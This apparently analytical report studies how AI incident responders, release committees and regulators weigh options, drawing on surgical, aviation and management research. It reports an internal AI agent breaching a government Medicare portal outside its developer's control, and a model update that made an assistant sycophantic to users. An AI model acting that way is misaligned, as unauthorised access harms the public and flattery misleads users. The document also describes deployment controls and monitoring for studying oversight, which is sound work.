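| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was behaving badly, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published the longer account |

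Before the release, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. So the company knew of the right explanation but did not connect it with the testers' reports in time. A tester may still have suspected sycophancy without recording it.

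Once the problem was clear, OpenAI could make both corrections without knowing the cause. Staff could write a new system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, knowing only what the model was doing wrong. Returning to the old version required even less knowledge, because it removed every change in the update, whichever one was responsible.

By 2 May, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Responders who looked for a single faulty change and removed it might have left part of the problem in place.

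The longer-term remedies did depend on the explanation. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI planned to refine its core training methods and system prompts, build more guardrails for honesty and let more users test models. Its longer account of the incident adds tests for sycophancy before each release.

OpenAI describes only one choice between alternatives in any detail, and it came before the incident. Staff asked whether to withhold the update because of the testers' subjective doubts, even though the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. They released it, which the company now says was "the wrong call". For some future updates, it plans an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model first. Such a phase would have been a third option for this update, besides releasing or withholding it.

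We can't tell from the account whether anyone suggested a volunteer trial in April, or which corrections staff discussed that Sunday. Companies have little reason to publish the ideas they rejected, so an idea's absence from the account doesn't mean that staff failed to think of it, and we can't calculate a generation loss. The timeline shows that OpenAI took no corrective action for about the first three of the five days between the first release and the full withdrawal. Noticing the problem sooner would probably have helped users more than considering a longer list of corrections.

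### Between leaving a model running and shutting it down

A rollback needs a satisfactory earlier version to return to. When there isn't one, responders may see only two options, to leave the model running or to shut it down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, listed 20 measures that a developer can take after releasing a model. Four are forms of shutdown, and the other 16 keep the model available to at least some users. They fall into four groups, illustrated here with the refund agent:

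| What the developer limits | Examples from the list | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people, or keep access only for an approved list | Serve only customers whose details staff have checked |
| Rates | Cap the number of prompts, users or calls to other software | Allow ten refunds an hour |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, restrict its autonomy | Let it propose refunds but not pay them |
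| Uses and tools | Ban high-stakes uses, narrow the model to one purpose, cut off tools | Let it answer questions only |

The groups suit different problems. Filtering outputs might stop a model giving out dangerous biological designs, while a cap on prompts slows a misinformation campaign without ending it. Developers can also combine measures, for example by restricting autonomy only in high-stakes uses. The 16 measures make 120 pairs, so nobody will consider every combination in an emergency. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise describes the measures as a spectrum and adds that they depend on continuous monitoring and thresholds for when to use them.

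The options between leaving a model running and shutting it down matter more as shutdown becomes more damaging. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either model by then. Shutting down a model that many businesses rely on could break their services, and in some industries could lead to deaths. The developer would also lose money and perhaps customers. A responder who sees only two options might leave a dangerous model running because shutting it down looks worse.

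A company reluctant to shut down a model may see a cap on prompts as a reasonable compromise, even when immediate shutdown is the right response.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this choice with an invented company whose model is giving out dangerous information, including a method for developing airborne rabies. Attackers keep finding ways around its filters. The company considers a good intermediate option, which is to keep access only for approved customers. It rightly rejects this option because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and it withdraws the model from everyone.

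These measures work only while the developer controls access. Once anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers, the original developer can't restrict or withdraw those copies.

### The Medicare portal breach

In some incidents, responders have nothing left to shut down. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. Services Australia, which appears in the table below, is the agency responsible for Medicare.

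| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review spanning billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, using an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
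| 14 September | The team starts checking the report, while work to secure the portal is under way | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |

Most of the measures on O'Brien and colleagues' list would have helped little here. They limit what a released model can do for its users, but this agent was internal, and the breach was nearly two months old when OpenAI found it. The useful actions left were to warn the people affected, repair the portal and find out what else the agent had done. Elsewhere in their framework, O'Brien and colleagues do tell developers to alert authorities and customers.

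In its email, OpenAI said that one of its models had found a "security vulnerability", and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia's staff responded much as one would to a vulnerability, by checking it and securing the portal. But the email also supported a wider explanation, that an AI agent had acted outside its developer's control. That explanation would suggest other actions, such as asking whether the agent had entered other systems and alerting the officials responsible for AI safety. Eighteen days after the email, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident.

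The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that existing procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they did not consider its wider implications for policy and regulation early on. Of the evidence here from real AI incidents, this comes closest to showing that uncertainty about the explanation can delay the actions that depend on it.

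This is still one case, and the reviewers who judged it knew how it ended. Some officials may have thought of the wider explanation immediately but chose to confirm the facts first, which is sensible when a report arrives through a public inbox. Their delay also looks minor beside OpenAI's. The government heard nothing for the first 83 of the 92 days, and PM&C found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method.

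Later actions did address the wider problem. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that by the end of September, the government had ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November the government backed the review's 18 recommendations. One was to consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. A cybersecurity team could not have taken such steps itself, so it could best help bring them about by telling other officials early.

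Emails can establish when people learned of an incident, but they are a poor record of the explanations those people considered. British detectives keep a closer record during serious investigations by logging their decisions and reasons. *Analyzing Decision Logs to Understand Decision Making in Serious Crime Investigations* (Dando and Ormerod, 2017) used such logs to study which hypotheses detectives generated. Experienced detectives appeared to do more to avoid settling on one explanation too early. But officers differed widely in how they documented decisions, and the format of the logs limited their use.

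A similar log for AI incidents could record each explanation, when somebody first suggested it and why the team dropped it. Investigators could then tell whether a team never considered that an agent might be acting outside its developer's control, or considered it and waited. They would still miss any idea that nobody wrote down, and keeping the log would take time during an emergency.

### When a deadline helps

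Police officers who believed they were short of time generated fewer hypotheses, but a large emergency exercise found that time pressure can also get people to act. Fradera (2015), in *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, describes the exercise, a two-day simulation of an aeroplane crash over a city, which Alison, Power and colleagues studied. Nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies, including police, transport and health services, worked in separate rooms and received information suited to their roles. For example, the ambulance room received casualty figures, while other teams had to consider whether terrorism had caused the crash and whether damage to a power station would affect hospitals.

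The researchers focused on six issues that experts had identified as critical. When an issue needed more than two agencies, the agencies were more likely to act successfully if they felt time pressure. Without time pressure, people kept collecting information inside their own agency instead of coordinating with the others. The proposed explanation is that people put off hard choices because they expect to regret them, even though they can monitor and correct an imperfect decision after making it.

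The agencies communicated well about the handover from the emergency services to the local authority, even though it had no clear deadline. The strategy team had set the handover as an explicit goal. People spent less time on discussion within their own agency and started planning for the handover during the initial response. A clear goal may therefore have some of the same effects as a deadline.

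Six issues in one exercise are weak evidence, because the urgent issues may have differed from the others in other ways too. The result also concerns whether agencies acted rather than how many options they considered. People who delay may know every option and dislike them all, in which case more ideas would not help.

The exercise and the police experiment are compatible if pressure makes people act sooner and consider fewer explanations. For an AI incident, that would favour a short deadline for limiting the damage and alerting other organisations, and a longer one for determining the cause. Services Australia's team, for example, could have passed on a report marked as unconfirmed while it continued checking. However, false alarms could lead other agencies to ignore later warnings.

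### Do playbooks remind responders of options or confine them?

Organisations often prepare for incidents by writing playbooks, which are instructions for particular kinds of emergency. A playbook can remind responders of an action that none of them would have remembered, but it might also lead them to consider only the causes and actions it lists.

Surgery provides good evidence that checklists help. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013), 17 operating-room teams managed 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23% without them. These were trained professionals working in their own field, so even experts can forget actions they know.

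The trial tested whether checklists helped doctors remember correct steps they already knew. The checklists covered the emergencies in the scenarios, so the trial could not show what happens when a team has a checklist for the wrong emergency or when no checklist fits. Those are the cases where a playbook might limit the options people consider.

The fault-tree experiments give some reason to expect that a playbook will limit what responders think of, because people underestimated how likely the causes missing from the diagram were. A playbook that lists five kinds of incident could make a sixth seem less likely than it is. The Australian case fits this explanation, but it fits a simpler one equally well, that the procedures left out AI agents without stopping anyone from thinking of them. There was also no comparison with officials who had no procedures, and those officials might have been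 slower.

How much confinement matters depends on how often incidents match the playbook. Suppose a playbook prevents 17 missed steps in every 100 when it fits, as in the surgical trial, and causes c extra missed steps per 100 when it doesn't. It reduces missed steps overall if the share of incidents it fits is greater than:

c / (17 + c)

A playbook is worth having if it fits more than 23% of incidents when c is 5, more than half when c is 17, and more than two-thirds when c is 34. None of the studies discussed here measured c. The formula also counts every step equally, although a missed step in an unfamiliar AI incident could do far more harm than one in a routine fault.

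Arguments for AI playbooks sometimes depend on developers foreseeing the incident. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented examples, a company lets users send its model more prompts per hour, and people begin using agents built on the model to destabilise politics and steal trade secrets. The company's security team already has a playbook for this, so it restores the old limit. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that incidents are hard to foresee, listing the uncertainty of AI risks among the main challenges and recommending that each incident inform later plans.

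The list of corrections may confine responders less than a playbook for one event, because it groups actions by what they limit. A responder who has never seen a particular failure can still consider restricting users, rates, capabilities or tools. The list covers explanations much less well, so a team that relies on it could contain an incident quickly but misunderstand its cause.

Preparation can also make more actions available. In the example of the restored prompt limit, the company exempts emergency services and energy companies, which it can do because it has already put them on an approved list. A company without that list might think of the same exemption during the incident but be unable to identify those customers quickly enough. A reminder of the option would not help, because the company should have collected the information before the incident began.

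## Which choices do deployment gatekeepers weigh besides release and refusal?

Deployment gatekeepers can restrict a model before it has harmed anyone, but they may be asked only a yes-or-no question, such as whether to launch on Tuesday. None of the research discussed here counted the options that AI release committees consider. Management researchers have counted options in other organisations and found that managers often weigh one proposal against doing nothing.

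### Deciding on a single proposal

*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) drew on 356 decisions by managers in medium to large organisations in the US and Canada, including hospitals, manufacturers and government agencies. Nutt interviewed key participants about how they had decided, then followed each decision for two years. The managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of cases. Decisions with several options succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest.

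The popular version of this finding gives a lower figure. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the business author Chip Heath credited Nutt with showing that leaders consider exactly one alternative in 70% of important decisions, while the 1999 article implies more than 80%.

Nutt found that managers often became attached to their first idea. For example, an air-conditioning manufacturer agreed to develop a part for a solar heat pump, then spent eight years looking for a suitable material without finding one. The chief executive never tried to redesign the pump without that part or looked for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. Nutt says these managers don't ask broader questions, such as how to increase sales. A release committee might likewise ask only whether to launch a model, and not how security firms could use it without criminals getting it too.

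Managers who searched more widely generally did better:

| How managers found their solution | Decisions | Still in full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Took a ready-made solution | 223 | 41% |
| Copied one organisation | 25 | 59% |
| Combined ideas from several organisations | 21 | 78% |
| Searched the market once | 34 | 51% |
| Searched repeatedly, learning each time | 9 | 100% |
| Designed something new | 44 | 53% |

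The perfect score comes from only nine decisions. A method that works two times in three would succeed in all nine about once in 38 tries. The gap between 56% and 70% is also uncertain. If 71 decisions had several options, which is about the maximum consistent with Nutt's figure, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 2 to 26 percentage points.

Nutt's definition of success is also a problem, because his main test was whether the organisation put the decision into use and kept it there. A merger succeeded if the companies completed it, and a new computer system failed if staff went on using the old one. By that standard, releasing a dangerous model would be a success as long as the model stayed on sale. Biney, DesArmier and colleagues, in *How Often Do Companies Make Right Decisions*, treat Nutt's figures as showing how often companies decided correctly, but a measure of use can't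 show that.

Nutt's earlier study of 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*, did include merit among its measures of success. Managers were most successful when they combined useful practices from several sources, but they seldom did this.

Gemunden and Hauschildt (1985), in *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*, compared the number of options in each decision with later ratings of its quality. According to Chip and Dan Heath's book *Decisive*, about 40% of the decisions with two or more alternatives were rated "very good", compared with 6% of the yes-or-no decisions. However, nishio notes in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making* that decisions with four options scored lower. There were only four of these, and all concerned highly complex problems.

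### Fast companies with more alternatives

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, found that companies that made decisions faster considered more options. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of the top team at eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985. They counted each alternative that anyone mentioned and noted whether the team had considered them together or one after another.

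| Firm and decision | Alternatives | Considered | Months to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap: alliance | 4 | together | 3 |
| Forefront: new product | 3 | together | 2 |
| Promise: strategy | 3 | together | 4 |
| Triumph: strategy | 4 | together | 1.5 |
| Triumph: new product | 2 | together | 1.5 |
| Omicron: whether to change strategy | 2 | together | 12 |
| Omicron: which new strategy | 2 | together | 6 |
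| Neutron: alliance | 2 | one by one | 12 |
| Alpha: new product | 2 | one by one | 12 |
| Presidential: new product | 2 | one by one | 18 |

The five faster decisions had 3.2 alternatives on average, and the five slower ones had two. But Triumph chose a product from only two alternatives in six weeks, while Omicron considered two together and still took a year.

Eisenhardt suggests that comparing options makes their strengths and weaknesses easier to see and keeps people from becoming too attached to one. It also provides a fallback. When Zap's preferred partner left the negotiations, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. Presidential spent nine months on one product, and when that fell through, it needed another five months to find a replacement. The faster teams also analysed each option less deeply, which probably saved time.

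All these findings are correlations. The fast microcomputer firms also had more up-to-date information and more experienced advisers, and Eisenhardt developed the explanation from the same eight firms. Good management could also explain Nutt's result. Suppose the number of options considered has no effect, and half the managers are capable and succeed 73% of the time, while the other half succeed 45% of the time. If the capable managers consider several options in 36% of their decisions and the others in 4%, then decisions with several options succeed 70% of the time and the rest 56%. These invented figures reproduce Nutt's gap.

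The problem may also affect both how many options people consider and how the decision turns out. A hard problem might make people look for more options and still end badly, as may have happened with the four German decisions. A powerful executive's pet project might come with no alternatives and fail because nobody else wanted it. The studies therefore give release committees a reason to look for a second plan, but they don't show how much looking for one would help.

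### Seven ways to vary a release

A release committee has many possible plans to look for. For the model that is unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, it could vary at least seven things:

| What can vary | Question for the committee | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Who gets it first? | Software maintainers get a month to fix flaws before anyone else has access |
| Users | Who may use it? | Only security firms that have passed a check |
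| Safeguards | Which requests will it refuse? | Requests to write attack code |
| Tools | What can it act on? | Files the user supplies, but no outside networks |
| Scale | How much can people use it? | A daily limit for each customer |
| Monitoring | What will the company watch? | Staff review unusual security requests |
| Withdrawal | What would end or narrow the release? | Access stops after a confirmed attack |

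Some of these limits also appear in O'Brien and colleagues' list of corrections, but here the committee sets them before any harm begins.

The committee could lose a lot by ignoring other options. Suppose launching as planned is worth 20, cancelling is worth 40, and giving maintainers and approved security firms early access is worth 85. A committee that considers only launching and cancelling has a generation loss of 45, even if it chooses perfectly between them.

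With three settings for each of the seven choices, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans, far too many to compare, so the committee needs a few plans that differ in important ways. Plans to launch in one week, two weeks or a month differ only in timing, so the best of them may be little better than the first.

### From GPT-2 to Fable and Mythos

Developers have gradually learned to vary more of these choices. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. This staged release gave the company time to watch for misuse, but anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not take one back. With GPT-3 in 2020, the company kept the model on its own servers and had people apply for access,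 so it could choose users, monitor what they did and cut them off.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 combined many of these controls. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the company began distributing Claude Mythos Preview under strict limits in early April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient and gave only a handful of organisations access. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. It also released the same model, with fewer safeguards, to selected users under the name Mythos 5.

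Safeguards can include options besides answering and refusing. legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a system that could pass sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. It also reports that Anthropic would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days for safety.

Gatekeepers continued to make choices after the release. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that government directives had caused earlier Fable and Mythos models to be withdrawn. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company later restored access to Fable 5 and changed its biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic could make both changes because it kept the model on its own servers.

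In November, Anthropic again released one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. A committee choosing between releasing and withholding a single product could easily miss the option of giving different users different versions.

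Anthropic didn't necessarily overlook the plan in April. If the company was right that no existing safeguards were good enough, engineers had to build better ones before a safe public version could be available, and leaving that option out caused no generation loss. Gatekeepers can therefore increase their future options by funding work on safeguards early, just as incident responders can by preparing in advance.

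### What companies make their decision-makers write down

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives an internal advisory group three options after it reviews a model's safeguards: recommend the proposed release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or different conditions for release. OpenAI's leaders then decide. The framework provides for alternatives, but mainly after the group has found fault with the first plan.

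The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate before the company makes the model generally available. If the body finds it inadequate, the company could still try a narrower release, but only if someone proposes one.

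Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write risk reports on the models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the measures against them. All three frameworks produce a written record of risks and safeguards, but a committee could apparently follow any of them without writing down a second release plan or its reasons for rejecting one.

State legislation has a similar emphasis. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan that would require major developers to publish safety and security protocols describing how they assess and reduce risks and how they protect their models. California and New York have since enacted laws based on their bills. Even an excellent general policy may not record what a company's committee considered for a particular model.

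A good safety case could even narrow the discussion. Staff who have spent weeks showing that one plan is safe have a reason to defend it, much as the heat pump company kept working on one design. But writing a full safety case for every alternative would take a lot of work and could leave less time to test the most likely plan. A paragraph on each rejected plan would take less work and would at least show which ones the committee considered.

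### What US bills would let a regulator do

Governments can be deployment gatekeepers too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Checks on a model | Other powers and rules |
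|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test it before internal or external use | Government safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, required levels of human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations evaluate it, and the developer needs approval before release | A licensing system for advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate it | No binding federal safety standards |

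The SAFE AI Act gives the regulator the widest choice. Besides blocking a release, the regulator could step in before a model is finished by requiring a company to limit the computing power or other resources that go into it, or to keep people involved in AI research that the company might otherwise automate. According to the think tank FAI, the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

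Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the regulator might have few options besides halting a model or leaving it alone. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, argues that a release requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, can assess new models. It adds that, with only about five leading developers, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors would. Conditions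 on a release would probably add to this work, because somebody has to check that the company meets them. An overstretched agency might therefore approve or refuse models outright even if the law allows conditional release.

The law can also make refusal harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. The draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If officials don't believe they could win a case for blocking a model, they may stop treating refusal as an option.

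Conversely, a regulator with only the power to refuse may still be able to obtain restrictions by bargaining. It could tell a developer that it would approve the model for verified security firms but not for everyone, and the developer could come back with that plan.

### Why a firm threshold might be better

The main reason to prefer a firm yes-or-no threshold is to prevent bargaining. For example, a company might have a rule that it will not release a model that can plan a serious cyberattack until the model's safeguards pass a specified test. If there is instead a list of intermediate plans, an executive with a launch date can negotiate over them. The executive might get the number of approved customers raised from twenty to two hundred and then get a daily limit doubled, with each change looking too small to justify a fight.

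In a September 2026 letter to US senators, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups express the broader distrust of companies behind this argument. They want the government to set binding safety standards and argue that voluntary commitments restrict companies only as much as the companies allow. The letter doesn't compare firm thresholds with graded restrictions, and a government could impose either. But its complaint applies to restrictions that a company can loosen on its own.

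Anthropic's move from a handful of users in April to a public release in June could look like this kind of erosion. It could also be what a careful developer would do if the new safeguards had solved the problem that justified the earlier limits. The dates fit both explanations. Better evidence would be a test of the safeguards that the company set in April and Fable 5 passed in June.

A simple calculation shows when the danger of compromise outweighs the value of having more options. Take models that would cross the threshold, so that a firm rule always leads to refusal. In some cases a restricted release would be safe and worth 30 points more than refusal. In a fraction d of cases it would be unsafe and worth 200 points less. Suppose a committee that considers restricted release always chooses it when it is safe, but also chooses it in half the unsafe cases. Considering it is better on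 average if:

30(1 − d) > 0.5 × 200 × d

This holds when d is below about 23%. If an unsafe release costs 2,000 points instead of 200, d must be below about 3%. A firm rule therefore makes more sense when the possible harm is very large and the committee is bad at resisting pressure. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often release committees accept a compromise they should reject.

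Firm thresholds can be weakened too. People who want to launch can argue that a test was unrealistic or that the model barely exceeded the threshold, or they can change the rule. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell too far behind its models' capabilities, but the February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. A rule may be especially tempting to weaken if stopping is the only response it allows, because following it is so disruptive.

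A committee can have a firm threshold and still consider several plans. To help people think of options, it could list a delayed launch, a release to approved firms and a public version with safeguards, then reject any that fail a test it fixed beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that did something similar when it considered a release to approved customers and rejected it as unsafe.

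The test for release still has to suit the release plan. A model too dangerous for the public might be safe for ten hospitals to use, and a rule that considers only the model's capabilities would forbid both releases. The case for such a blunt rule is strongest when a company plans to let people download the model, because it could not correct a bad compromise afterwards. When the model stays on the company's servers, a committee can start with a few users and widen access later, provided it decides in advance what evidence would justify each step.

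## What happens to the options considered when an AI recommends one answer?

An overseer who is short of ideas can ask an AI system for one. Suppose the responder dealing with the misdirected refunds asks an assistant what to do, and it recommends undoing last night's software update. The responder, who has not yet thought of anything else, now looks through the logs for signs that the update was at fault. If they find nothing against the idea, they may feel they have finished, even though they never looked for other options.

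A recommendation can also help. The responder might not have thought of undoing the update, which might be the best response. A recommendation adds one option to the considered set but may discourage the person from adding more, so it can raise or lower the generation loss.

The evidence comes mainly from studies of pilots planning routes and volunteers guessing incomes or house prices. No study discussed here measured how a recommendation changes the options that overseers of AI consider.

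### One suggestion on the scale of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation that still guides much research. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At higher levels the computer also acts, at first only with the person's approval. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, has a shorter version for air traffic control. At level 5 of that version, the computer carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves", which also describes Claude Code's approval prompt.

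The scale describes what the computer offers, but people may consider more or fewer options. To find out which options people consider, researchers have to watch them explore as well as record what they choose.

### Thirty pilots and three planning aids

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, did both. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change an aircraft's route around bad weather. Each pilot worked through the same four flights while thinking aloud. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version of a computer planning aid:

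| Version | How the pilot got a new route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | Plotted it on a map, point by point, while the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and altitude |
| On request | Could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them |
| Automatic | Had both tools, but the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem |

All three versions displayed the same weather data, and every pilot could sketch routes. The researchers counted how many pilots worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction, such as both north and south of a storm:

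| Flight | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The options clearly narrowed on the first flight. None of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer also worked out a route in a different direction, and 18 of them flew the computer's route. Only two of the pilots who had to sketch their routes chose that same route, while six flew a wider detour around the storm.

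The think-aloud records suggest why. Pilots sketching a route had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where they could turn south or keep going around the storm. There they could see how close the shorter route came to the bad weather, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north. Nearly all the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and concluded it was fine. All the routes they chose were reasonable, so the narrowing did no harm on this flight.

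On the second flight, the computer's help improved the decisions, even though the sketching pilots had explored more directions. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes, 19 went north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three had not looked at the wind map.

### The flight where the computer was wrong

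The researchers designed the third flight so that the computer would give bad advice. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells that might merge. A western route was safer, but the computer suggested it only if the pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

One pilot in the sketching group, three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the poor eastern route. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The difference is three pilots, and a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time if the design made no difference. Sketching did not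 guarantee a good route, since another pilot in that group went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

This flight is puzzling because the automatic group explored the most. Nine of its ten pilots worked out routes in more than one direction, so at least three of the four who chose badly had done so. The count may be high because the computer had already drawn one route for them, and they may have needed to add only one more. Even so, they had looked beyond the computer's suggestion.

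Several of these pilots noted the computer's suggested eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected the western one because of moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight. They saw no other alternative and went back to the computer's route. Their comments didn't indicate that they had considered whether the storms around that route might move. One pilot said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had selected.

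Most of this looks like selection loss, because the pilots considered a western route and rejected it. But they may also have missed an option. For the pilot who changed his mind, the turbulence reached only 29,000 feet, and the aircraft could fly at 33,000. Another pilot, in the on-request group, planned to fly the turbulent stretch of his own western route at a higher altitude. A pilot can therefore explore both directions and still miss a small change that would make one of them work.

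Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for these results because it would not explain why the pilots made the effort to work out alternatives. They thought the design changed what pilots looked at, and the consequences depended on the flight.

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) extended the work to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. A brittle system works well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails badly in others. An early suggestion from the computer influenced how people assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. This weakens the usual safeguard against brittleness, which is to have a person make the final decision. The 30 pilots in this paper appear to be the same ones as before, so only the dispatchers are new evidence.

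### Helping pilots before the emergency

Thirty years later, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared recommendations with a different kind of help. In their simulator, 32 professional pilots chose where to land when they could not continue to their destination. Every version of the decision aid had a table of nearby airports. The recommendation version appeared only in an emergency and marked up to three airports as the best choices, which put it between levels 3 and 4 on the automation scale.

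The alternative, continuous support, made the table available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow and red, but never recommended an airport. Pilots could use the table to prepare a plan before anything went wrong. A third group had continuous support and then recommendations in the emergency, and a fourth had only the plain table.

In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and seemed a natural choice. But other aircraft bound for Hamburg would go there too, and the system did not take this traffic into account. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering it:

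| Version | Chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |

Only the difference between the recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. The gap between six pilots and four is too small to show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The highlights may also have misled pilots. The system used red to mark slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they judged the runways safe.

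All eight pilots who received recommendations considered airports they had picked themselves. Five also considered the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover. The other three ignored the recommendations, and two of them thought of the traffic and went elsewhere. Ignoring the advice may have freed them to think about what the system had missed, but pilots who were already more independent might have been more likely to ignore it.

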